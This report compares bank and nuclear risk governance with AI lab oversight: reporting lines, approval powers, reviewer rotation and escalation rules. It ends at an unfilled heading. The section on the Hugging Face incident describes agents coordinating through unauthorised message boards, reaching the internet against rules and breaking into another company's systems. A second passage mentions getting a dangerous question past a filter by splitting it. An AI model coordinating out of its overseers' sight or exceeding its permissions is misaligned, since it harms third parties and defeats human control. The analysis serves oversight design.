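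The central functions did have some influence over managers' pay in the business. Each year Loughlin and the head of human resources recommended whether to cut managers' pay for risk failures. In February 2015 Loughlin considered the Community Bank a "close call", and they recommended no cut. That month a report to the board also downgraded the risk from high to medium. Los Angeles sued the bank three months later. The next year Loughlin and the head of human resources recommended cutting some managers' incentive pay by between 1% and 3%.

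### From the first warnings to the end of sales goals

The abuses ran for at least 14 years. Wells Fargo's internal investigators noticed an increase in cases in 2002. In August 2004 one of their managers reported that staff felt they couldn't meet the goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone took it further. The bank dropped the goals on 1 October 2016.

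The Community Bank tracked a simple measure of the problem throughout, the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Customers can have innocent reasons for leaving an account empty, but a steady fall over seven years should have led someone outside the division to ask why.

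The board had worse information than Loughlin. In May 2015 its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the Community Bank and received a report that disclosed 230. The directors found that the total was left out because Anderson had disputed the investigators' figures. The board learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011. Anderson has argued that this was a small number because it came to less than one person per year for each of the 6,000 branches, but it includes only the people the bank caught.

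### How far the reporting line was to blame

Wells Fargo's directors thought the reporting line was an important cause. The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central risk organisation in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Its divisional risk officers now report to the chief risk officer. The directors criticised themselves for not centralising sooner.

Their own evidence is more mixed. The internal investigators were independent of the Community Bank and apparently felt free to pursue cases, yet their 2004 report changed nothing. The auditors, who were also independent, rated the division's detection of sales abuses "Effective" in December 2013, during the quarter when allegations and related departures peaked. They were reassured that the bank investigated violations and dismissed those responsible, and they didn't interview branch staff to find out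 why the violations kept happening.

Some central managers also shared the division's view of the problem. The chief operational risk officer, to whom Anderson had a dotted-line report until 2013, knew of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year and considered that low for such a large business. She might have been no more alarmed if Anderson had reported to her by a solid line. According to the OCC, Loughlin testified that the bank's other divisional risk officers raised problems with him sooner. They had the same kind of reporting line, though not to Tolstedt, so the line alone doesn't explain what happened.

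The reporting line seems to have made it easy for the Community Bank to keep problems to itself, and Tolstedt, its forceful head, seems to have taken advantage of that. A solid reporting line to Loughlin would have removed Tolstedt's control over Anderson's career and let him instruct Anderson, but he would still have needed the authority to act on what she told him. The directors' findings call for some caution because the directors were explaining a failure under their own oversight, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

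John Stumpf, the chief executive, was the leading supporter of both the sales model and the independence of the businesses, and the heads of the control functions reported to him. Centralising risk staff under a risk chief who reports only to such a chief executive moves the conflict to a higher level of management. A second reporting line partly addresses this at large American banks. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, explains that the risk chief should report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

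### How the regulator's cases ended

The OCC charged Anderson and two audit executives, David Julian and Paul McLinko, in January 2020. In January 2025, after a 38-day hearing, it announced penalties of $10 million for Anderson, $7 million for Julian and $1.5 million for McLinko. It also banned Anderson from banking. The OCC found that she had failed to challenge the sales incentives or report known risks, and had misled examiners. All three appealed.

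The OCC later reduced or dropped all of those penalties. In April 2025 it settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. Anderson's case ended that October with no fine and no ban. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), she admitted nothing, the agency set aside its January decision, and neither side can treat the settlement as a ruling on the merits. Anderson has retired, but she must show the order to any bank that wants to employ her.

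In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, Anderson said the fall from $10 million to nothing "tells you everything you need to know". An OCC spokesperson said all the actions were "warranted and fully supported". Chris McNeil, the retired judge who heard the cases, guessed that the agency had expected to lose in the federal appeals courts. No court has upheld the January decision's findings against Anderson, so they remain allegations, but the directors' 2017 criticisms of her rest on a separate investigation.

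Loughlin had settled much earlier, agreeing in January 2020 to pay $1.25 million, according to the OCC. That was more than eight times what the two auditors later paid combined. The difference probably reflects when each person settled more than how much each was to blame. Still, Loughlin paid heavily for what happened in the Community Bank, which he had no power to direct. Anyone offered a similar post should ask what powers come with it. A company also can't count on penalties to make up for a poor reporting line, because they can take years. Anderson's case ended more than eight years after the bank dismissed her.

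### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

Central risk managers at Wells Fargo lacked information, but those at JPMorgan could see limits being broken, and the losses still grew. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits, and in 2012 it lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the trades in March 2013, based on more than 50 interviews and 90,000 documents, according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators*.

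The subcommittee found that the CIO's credit positions tripled in three months, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion. In mid-January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose on all but its worst days. It also pushed the entire bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. JPMorgan temporarily raised that limit from $125 million to $140 million. At the end of the month it gave the CIO a new VaR model, which cut the unit's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million without making the positions any safer.

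The person who built the new model worked in the CIO and reported to its trading side. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, which is twice as large, so price swings looked about half their true size. The bank withdrew the model in May and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

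Other measures gave stronger warnings. In February one projected that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades, a figure that a key risk manager dismissed as "garbage", ABI reported. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year. By mid-April the unit had exceeded its limit on sensitivity to credit prices by more than 1,000%. Managers tended to raise the limit or question the measure. The head of the CIO didn't order the traders to stop until 23 March.

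The unit's risk officers had little standing to insist. The CIO had no formally appointed chief risk officer until January 2012, when someone with little risk management experience took the job. The bank's central risk chief was also new that month. Reporting directly to the bank's central risk function would have protected the unit's risk staff from the traders' opinion of them, but it wouldn't have given them the experience to defend an unwelcome risk estimate. They also needed limits that the business couldn't get raised by arguing, and a model that someone outside the unit had built or at least tested properly.

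### Studies of many banks

Two failures can show how a reporting line goes wrong, but not how often it does. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used public filings to score the strength and independence of the risk function at each of the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) in the United States. The measures included whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

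Companies with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities when the financial crisis began. In the final version (*Journal of Finance*, 2013), they also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk afterwards, meaning their shares fell less on their worst days. They also earned a higher return on their assets, so the lower risk doesn't seem to have reduced their profits.

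For a company choosing a reporting line, the score's main weakness is that it measures the status of risk managers at the top. A bank could score well because it paid its risk chief generously, even if the risk officers in its divisions answered to the business heads. Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and growing risk budgets while its Community Bank was hiding its problems.

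In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board with those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks where the risk officer reported to the board had significantly better, or less negative, share returns and returns on equity in the 2007–08 crisis. More familiar signs of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

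This is the closest available evidence on reporting lines, but it covers one crisis, and few banks had a risk chief who reported to the board. It also concerns the top of the risk function, as Ellul and Yerramilli's score does. And it measures returns, which are an imperfect guide to risk because a bank's foolish gamble can pay off.

*Risk governance*, a later Cranfield University study of American bank holding companies, points in a similar direction. It found that companies whose boards adopted formal practices for setting how much risk to accept performed better, and it also linked the practices to tail risk. But these practices are different from a reporting line, and the companies adopted them after regulators intervened, when they probably made other changes too.

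### Whether strong risk functions cause lower risk

Cautious banks may simply be more willing to appoint powerful risk managers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 40 cautious banks and 40 aggressive ones. Each cautious bank has a 5% chance of a large loss, each aggressive bank has a 15% chance, and the risk function has no effect on either. If 30 of the cautious banks but only 10 of the aggressive ones have strong risk functions, the results are as follows:

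| | Cautious banks | Aggressive banks | Average chance of a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk function | 30 | 10 | 7.5% |
| Weak risk function | 10 | 30 | 12.5% |

A researcher comparing the two rows would find 40% fewer large losses at banks with strong risk functions, even though those functions had no effect on losses.

Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may first hire a strong risk chief to manage it, which would make strong risk functions look less useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with both problems, and their result held. They compared each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution between companies, and they used statistical methods meant to allow for past risk influencing the present strength of the risk function.

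That makes a real effect more likely but doesn't prove one. If a new chief executive promotes the risk chief and sells the riskiest assets in the same year, we could mistake the effect of the chief executive's caution for the effect of the promotion when we compare the bank before and after. Studying a law that forces banks to appoint risk chiefs avoids some of this difficulty, because the banks don't choose whether to appoint one. But the Cleveland paper points out that banks might comply and treat the requirement as "nothing more than a nuisance". A lab that creates a central risk post only to satisfy a regulator could treat it the same way.

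### What carries over to AI labs

The statistical results apply less well to AI labs than the two cases do. All three studies measure how the banks themselves fared, using figures such as bad loans, profits and share returns. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. A strong risk function might protect a lab's profits well but do little for anyone else, unless its managers have told it to count harm to outsiders.

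Wells Fargo is the better comparison. Until well into 2015, many of its managers believed that the sales abuses did customers no harm, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm. The bank's lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was small. A lab could make the same mistake by judging a model's risks from complaints, fines and lost customers. A central risk chief who used only those measures would be independent of the builders but still miss most of the danger.

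Labs also have few past losses to learn from. A bank can test its VaR model against years of daily prices, and JPMorgan's managers still disputed the numbers. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks carried out with AI models, so a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous often has to defend a judgement. Such judgements are easily biased, like the forensic experts' more subjective scores, so who controls a tester's pay probably matters more at a lab than at a bank.

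That favours giving the solid reporting line to a risk chief outside research and product development, while the testers keep working close to the builders. The head of the model team can supply facts for the biologist's appraisal, such as whether he met deadlines or misunderstood the system, but shouldn't rate him or see his reports before the risk chief does. The risk chief also needs direct access to test results, to avoid depending on one person inside the team as Loughlin did. OpenAI's safety staff report up through executives responsible for research, which is somewhere between reporting to the business head and reporting to a separate risk chief.

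The risk chief should report to the chief executive on daily work, but a board committee should set the risk chief's pay and appraise their performance, because a lab's chief executive is often the keenest on the next launch, much as Stumpf was on sales at Wells Fargo. A small lab may not be able to afford a separate risk organisation, but it can still have a board member set the pay of its one safety lead.

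Few reporting lines can remove the conflict of interest created by share ownership. Many lab employees own shares in the company, so a biologist with an independent manager may still become richer if the model ships on time. The company could pay its risk staff more in salary and less in shares, or delay their share awards for several years so that a later disaster would reduce their value. Delayed awards work only for harms that eventually lower the share price, so they don't address losses that fall entirely on other people.

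## Giving challengers approval power and secure posts

A tester with an independent manager can still be overruled every time. At Wells Fargo, the chief risk officer could only try to persuade the managers of the Community Bank, and for years they carried on much as before. A challenger's influence depends on what happens when the decision-maker disagrees, and on whether the challenger keeps the job afterwards.

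### Four strengths of challenge

Suppose the biologist from the earlier example discovers, two days before launch, that he can get a dangerous question past the filter by splitting it up. The company could have given him any of four powers. If he can only advise, the chief executive listens and then decides. If he has a right to a written answer, the chief executive can still overrule him but must first explain why in writing. Under joint approval, the model can't ship until both of them have signed. With a veto, the model ships unless he stops it.

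Joint approval and a veto are easy to confuse because a challenger can block a launch with either. But if the challenger hasn't finished testing, the launch has to wait under joint approval, whereas under a veto it can go ahead unless the challenger objects.

| Power | If he objects | If he hasn't finished | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The chief executive can ignore him | The model ships | Ignoring him costs nothing |
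| Written answer | The chief executive can overrule him with reasons | The model ships | The reasons can become a formality |
| Joint approval | The model waits | The model waits | A slow reviewer blocks good releases |
| Veto | The model waits | The model ships | He must find the problem in time |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the power to advise, while the board's committee has something closer to a veto.

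The simplest way to strengthen advice is to require a written answer. A chief executive who has to write that the model's answers reveal little beyond a textbook may notice that nobody has compared them with one. The board can also read the exchange a year later. But answers take time. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file formal dissents, known as Differing Professional Opinions, and the agency responds to them. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced nuclear power, urged the NRC to respond faster, match the effort to the safety significance of the issue, and find ways to settle disputes without escalation. An AI lab that releases models every few weeks would need to answer within days and hold the launch until it had done so.

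### Mortgages that needed a second approval

The best evidence on approval power comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), a study of about 75,000 mortgage applications that a major European bank handled between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for how much they lent, but it paid risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many borrowers defaulted.

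A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details into a computer system, which produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and compared the loan with the value of the home. The officer could approve a loan alone unless its rating or size crossed a cut-off, in which case a risk manager also had to approve it. The bank rejected anything rated 9 or worse. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. One of them turned down an application for an old house because nobody had included the cost of repairs, which the applicants couldn't afford. The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

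The risk managers saw the riskier applications, so a simple comparison of default rates can't show whether their work was useful. Within two years, borrowers defaulted on 3.18% of the loans that needed a risk manager's approval and on 2.81% of the others. Berg's 2014 working paper describes two fairer comparisons.

One test compares loans on either side of the cut-off. From May 2009, for loans of 90–100% of the home's value, a loan officer could approve an applicant rated 5 alone but needed a risk manager for one rated 6. Only 2.54% of borrowers rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5, although borrowers rated 6 were expected to default more often. After allowing for the trend across ratings, Berg estimated that the risk managers' involvement cut the odds of default by about two-thirds. There was no such drop between the two ratings before May 2009, when loan officers could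 approve both alone.

The other comparison uses the rule change. Until April 2009, only loans for more than the home's value needed a risk manager. In May the bank extended the requirement to some other risky loans. The odds of default on these loans fell by almost 60% relative to loans whose treatment hadn't changed. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the fall came suddenly when the rule changed.

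These results are strong evidence that the risk managers caused the improvement. A recovering economy could explain a gradual fall in defaults, but not a gap between neighbouring ratings that appeared only after the bank moved the cut-off. Berg also confirmed with staff that the bank didn't use the cut-offs for anything else, such as setting interest rates. Loan officers could have altered an applicant's details to avoid a review, so Berg repeated the analysis using the details they had first entered. The estimated reduction in defaults shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

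A rough calculation suggests that the risk managers' rejections saved the bank more in losses from defaults than it gave up in margin from good borrowers. Suppose 100 loans near the cut-off would have led to five defaults over two years without any review. If the risk managers reject 20 and halve the default rate among the other 80, two of those 80 default. The other three defaults would therefore have come from the rejected 20, a rate of 15%. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on such loans, so it would have lost about 2.3% a year on the rejected ones, more than the typical margin of about 1%. If the risk managers reject a third of the loans instead, the yearly loss is about 1.6%, still more than the margin.

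Berg credits the risk managers' different incentives, not greater skill. Their involvement helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with relative beginners. That is encouraging for AI labs, where the builders usually know the system better than its reviewers. But a mortgage file is much easier for an outsider to understand than a new model, so the biologist probably needs more expertise than the bank's risk managers did.

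The study compares approval power with no review, so it doesn't show that approval power works better than advice. The loan officers might have dropped the worst applications after a critical email from someone who couldn't reject them. But the officers had a financial reason to ignore such an email, as would the head of a model team with a launch target.

### Whether a second approver makes the first one careless

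A common objection to joint approval is that the first person to sign will stop checking because someone else will catch any mistakes. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) suggesting that people may put in less effort when they see monitoring as an attempt to control them. Berg also cites Brown and co-workers, who found that loan officers responded to internal controls by inflating the parts of an assessment that nobody else could verify. The head of a model team could similarly overpraise a weak filter because she expects the biologist to be strict.

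Berg's main result is the best evidence on the other side. Defaults fell by more than half once a risk manager was involved, even after counting any harm from loan officers becoming careless or exaggerating in response. A second approver may even make the first more careful. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. Candidates rarely failed, Berg said, because having a devil's advocate was enough to make their supporters behave properly.

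The bank's loan officers already had little reason to be careful, though, because their pay depended on volume and others took the blame for defaults. A head of a model team who has to answer for a risk may check it thoroughly, so sharing approval could reduce her care by more. Suppose she finds 80% of the faults in her team's filter and the biologist finds half of the rest. Of 100 faults, 20 would remain without him and 10 with him. If his presence makes her less thorough, the company is worse off only when she finds fewer than 60, which means missing twice as many as before. If the second approver is weaker, a smaller drop in her thoroughness cancels the benefit. If the biologist found only a tenth of what she missed, joint approval would do harm once she found fewer than about 78.

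A company can reduce the danger by making the builder sign first, with her evidence attached, and recording every serious fault the biologist finds afterwards. Her performance appraisal should take those faults into account. The company should also keep the first completed version of any form used to decide whether a release needs the biologist's approval, because a builder who can edit her answers may discover which ones avoid a review.

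### Protection from dismissal

Approval power is of little use if the chief executive can dismiss the biologist for using it. Banks mainly protect the head of the risk function. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) call for an independent risk function under a chief risk officer with enough standing, resources and access to the board. According to a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the post.

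This rule forces a chief executive who wants to dismiss a risk chief to explain why to people who may disagree. It also covers quieter ways of weakening the role, such as giving half of the risk chief's duties to the head of research. But directors who rely on the chief executive for most of their information may approve the dismissal after hearing only one side, so they should speak to the risk chief alone before voting. The rule doesn't protect the risk chief's staff, so a lab that adopted it could still move the biologist to another job the week after he refused to sign.

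Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed going further in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). The paper took American independent agencies as its model. The Federal Reserve's governors, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct. The Federal Reserve also funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress can't punish it by cutting its budget.

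Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group. Their members would have protection from removal, and the board would have to ratify appointments rather than just be consulted. Their work would have separate funding that didn't depend on the company's growth. Caputo's main concern was that the board needs information from these groups to check the chief executive, but the chief executive controls who sits on them. That concern still applies to the Safety Advisory Group because OpenAI's leadership picks its members.

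The separate funds would need to cover computing power as well as salaries, because even testers with secure salaries can't challenge much if they can't run tests. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

Caputo conceded that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could go towards useful products, and that American law had been moving against independent agencies for similar reasons. Such protection also depends on the balance of power within the company. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Caputo therefore thought labs would need outside regulation even if they adopted the proposal.

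### Moving reviewers before they get too comfortable

A secure post can make capture worse, because a reviewer who can't be moved has years to become friends with the builders. Rotation limits this by moving reviewers to another team after a fixed time, without changing their pay or rank.

Rotation can also change what people report before they move. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, used internal reports from a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers tended not to report bad news about a borrower if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to hand the borrower over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. In a 2008 version of the paper, Hertzberg and colleagues explained that admitting a problem did less harm to an officer's career than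 having a successor expose it.

The biologist faces a similar choice if he approved a filter in March and begins to doubt it in June. He may keep quiet and hope that nobody notices if he expects to review the same team indefinitely. But if he knows that a colleague will take over in September and test the filter again, he has a good reason to speak first. The company should therefore announce the date of the handover well in advance, because a surprise move would bring in a fresh reviewer but give the biologist no reason to raise his doubts beforehand.

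Rotation can backfire when nobody can tell who caused a problem. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that if a loan officer's knowledge of a borrower consists of impressions that nobody can verify, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer or the successor when the borrower defaults. Both may then make less effort. Much of a safety tester's knowledge also consists of such impressions, such as a sense that a model behaves oddly in long conversations. A lab that rotates testers should make each one leave a dated list of tests, results and unresolved concerns, so that the lab can later check what the successor was told.

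### Inspectors who live near nuclear plants

Since 1978, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and tried to balance familiarity with independence. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, based on work that ended in July 1983.

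The NRC at first limited each posting to three years, then extended the limit to five in 1981, partly because it had found no problem with the inspectors' objectivity. It still hadn't enforced the limit by 1983, because it feared inspectors would resign. Moving would have cost each of them an average of about $7,700 out of pocket. When the NRC began assigning regional inspectors to plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. The departures show how people reacted to an unwanted move, though not to rotation itself.

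Inspectors also told the GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, which is 20–40% of a five-year posting but only 10–20% of a ten-year one. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked unrelated, which led them to deeper problems. The GAO recommended encouraging moves without requiring them, and making more use of other checks, such as changing an inspector's supervisor every three years or sending the inspector to another plant for two weeks.

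The NRC kept its limit on how long inspectors can stay at one plant but made it longer. By August 1998 the limit was seven years, and the NRC (1998) said that, because of its budget, it didn't expect to return to five. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years because it was having trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Commissioner Hanson, who voted for the change, pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that inspectors live in the communities around their plants and that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. The NRC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff thought its other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity (NRC OIG, 2025).

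Those safeguards are fairly demanding. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Their managers must watch them work at least once a year, if practicable, and assess their objectivity in writing. Managers ask, among other things, whether an inspector independently verifies what the plant's staff say. But these checks can lapse. In 2025 the NRC rated itself red on giving inspectors experience of other sites, and attributed the rating to a government shutdown.

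Under the NRC's current rules, described in *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a promotion at the same plant doesn't restart the ten-year limit, and an inspector normally needs at least four years of other assignments before returning. A successor can arrive up to 12 months before the old inspector leaves, which preserves some of the old inspector's knowledge.

The NRC's experience doesn't show which limit is best, because it lengthened the limit mainly for cost and staffing reasons and has no comparison group of inspectors who stayed for good. Rotation is easier at an AI lab, where a tester can usually change teams without moving house. Models also change so quickly that a tester's detailed knowledge may be out of date within a year or two anyway. If the biologist needs three months to learn a new team's system, he would spend about an eighth of a two-year posting learning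 it. A limit of two or three years, with a month or two of overlap, seems a reasonable starting point.

### Delay and reviewers who are wrong

Joint approval suits rare decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait, such as releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The company still needs a deadline for the biologist's decision and a deputy who can sign if he is ill. If he misses the deadline, the question should go to the board's committee. If silence counted as approval, he would have only a veto, and builders would gain by sending him the model late. For minor updates, a right to a written answer is usually enough. The European bank similarly required a risk manager for only 11% of applications.

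A reviewer who can block releases will block some safe ones. Suppose a lab plans 20 releases a year, of which two are dangerous. A good reviewer blocks 80% of the dangerous releases and 10% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer blocks 1.6 dangerous releases and 1.8 safe ones a year, so more than half of the blocks are mistakes. The lab may still be much better off with the reviewer if a dangerous release would do far more harm than a delay. But a chief executive who looked only at the blocked releases would conclude that the reviewer was incompetent.

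The European bank restrained its risk managers with an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications. That can work with thousands of mortgages a year. A lab with 20 releases a year shouldn't copy it, because a reviewer who had already refused two might feel obliged to approve a third that was dangerous. It would be safer to allow appeals to the board's committee, which could overturn a refusal after hearing from both sides if it gave written reasons. The reviewer would keep their job even if overruled.

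Some reviewers are incompetent, and some refuse everything because nobody blames them for a product that never ships. A company that protects reviewers from removal still needs a way to deal with these cases. It could let the board, but not the chief executive, dismiss a reviewer for misconduct or for work that outside specialists judge to be persistently poor. Disagreeing with management or making one mistaken refusal wouldn't be grounds for dismissal. A single fixed term of about four years, with no reappointment, would also limit the damage from a bad appointment and give reviewers less reason to please management. Reviewers could still move between teams during the term. The company would lose some good reviewers when their terms ended. A few might also spend their last year trying to impress a future employer, so the company should restrict them from going straight to a job with the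 builders they reviewed.

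## Getting warnings from builders to challengers

A reviewer who can block a release will do so only if he hears about the problem in time. Builders usually see the first signs because they work with the model every day. Suppose an engineer on the model team from the earlier example notices that the model sometimes answers a dangerous question when a user asks it twice. The head of the model team thinks this is a logging error and tells the engineer to look into it after the launch. The biologist never hears about it, so he can't object.

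The head of the model team hasn't lied or broken a rule. But she owns the risk and also decided what counts as a warning, so the biologist never gets to use his powers. Escalation rules take part of that decision away from her by specifying in advance which concerns staff must pass to someone with more authority or a wider view.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that staff first saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test of the models' hacking ability, in which agents were also using an improvised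 message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Responders repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the breach to its own models until 20 July.

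The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither the board nor the importance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders who handled the incident eight days later. Those leaders could see a damaged service, and their staff fixed it. They apparently didn't know that agents in separate tests were working together, and that cooperation was a reason to keep the tests stopped even after the repair.

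The way people classified the problem may have made this worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". Security staff naturally ask whether the vulnerability is fixed. A researcher who studies whether models behave as intended would be more likely to ask why the agents were cooperating at all, but may never see a report filed under security.

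It's unclear whether builders ignored a warning to protect their own work. OpenAI doesn't say who the on-call staff were, whom they advised or why they thought the test could continue, and the staff may have had no stake in it. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post of the same day says they "should have". Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complained that the company had reflected little on its decision-making and safety culture. The outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focused on the agents.

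The reported break-up of the Preparedness team can't have caused any of this, because it came at the end of July. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

### The rules OpenAI added

OpenAI already had an incident response plan. Its governance framework lists employee reports among the ways the company can detect an incident, and describes the plan as containing procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams. The late-May sighting was the kind of event an employee might report. A plan that relies on people to judge whether an event is an incident can fail at that first judgement, however good the later steps are.

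In August, OpenAI announced four changes:

- Severity triggers will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. The examples include unauthorised coordination between agents.
- Named decision rights will settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment and approve a restart.
- If responders to the most severe alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
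- A centralised response will bring security, safety and alignment staff into the same process.

The first change might have helped most. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had seen unauthorised communication in late May, so a rule that sent every such sighting to one central team would have given OpenAI more than six weeks' warning.

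The 30-minute rule makes pausing the default, so responders no longer have to prove danger before they stop something. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. The 27 June alert was accurate, because the activity it described was happening. If responders can call an alert false because hacking is normal in a hacking test, the new rule might have let the same test continue. OpenAI should define a false alert as one in which the reported behaviour didn't happen, or stayed within limits that someone had approved beforehand.

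The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out the severity levels. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If that aim also applies to the most severe alerts, an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone had to stop it. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

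### Archegos and the shrinking breach

Credit Suisse had the numerical limits that OpenAI lacked, but its client Archegos Capital Management exceeded them for most of a year. Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and used the bank to bet on share prices with mostly borrowed money. The bank held a deposit, called margin, to cover its losses if Archegos couldn't pay. In March 2021 several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply, Archegos defaulted, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Four of the bank's directors investigated with outside lawyers, who conducted more than 80 interviews, and the bank published the findings in its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

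Archegos broke two of the bank's limits. The first was a $20 million cap on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose from a default in all but the worst 5% of cases. By August 2020 the estimate was $528 million. The second was a $250 million cap on the loss in a hypothetical market crash. Archegos reached $828 million in July 2020 and stayed over this limit almost every week until it defaulted.

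The bank responded mainly by changing how it measured the problem. At the end of August 2020, the head of risk within the business asked to use a milder hypothetical crash, in which developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The independent credit risk department agreed. Even under this milder test, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. In February 2021, the department raised that limit to $500 million, shortly after downgrading Archegos's credit rating. If both changes had applied in September, the bank would have recorded no breach of the crash limit for the same positions.

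Archegos also added bets that the whole market would fall. These lowered its measured loss in a hypothetical crash where all shares fell together, but gave much less protection against what happened, a fall in the few companies where it had concentrated its money.

People in both the first and second lines knew about the breaches or received reports of them:

| | What they knew or received | What they did |
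|---|---|---|
| Head of risk in the business (first line) | Both breaches, and an estimate that the bank's existing rules would require $3 billion more margin | Had staff design a milder proposal of about $1.3 billion |
| Two co-heads of the business (first line) | Weekly risk reports on Archegos | Each said the American swaps business wasn't his responsibility |
| Credit risk analyst and his supervisor (second line) | Both breaches, and weaknesses in the first line's risk unit | Pressed for more margin and took the case to an oversight committee |
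| Investment bank's chief risk officer (second line) | The breaches, through that committee | Set no deadline and told nobody more senior |

Credit Suisse's chief risk officer and the chief executive of its investment bank recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before Credit Suisse declared it in default.

### Why nobody stopped it

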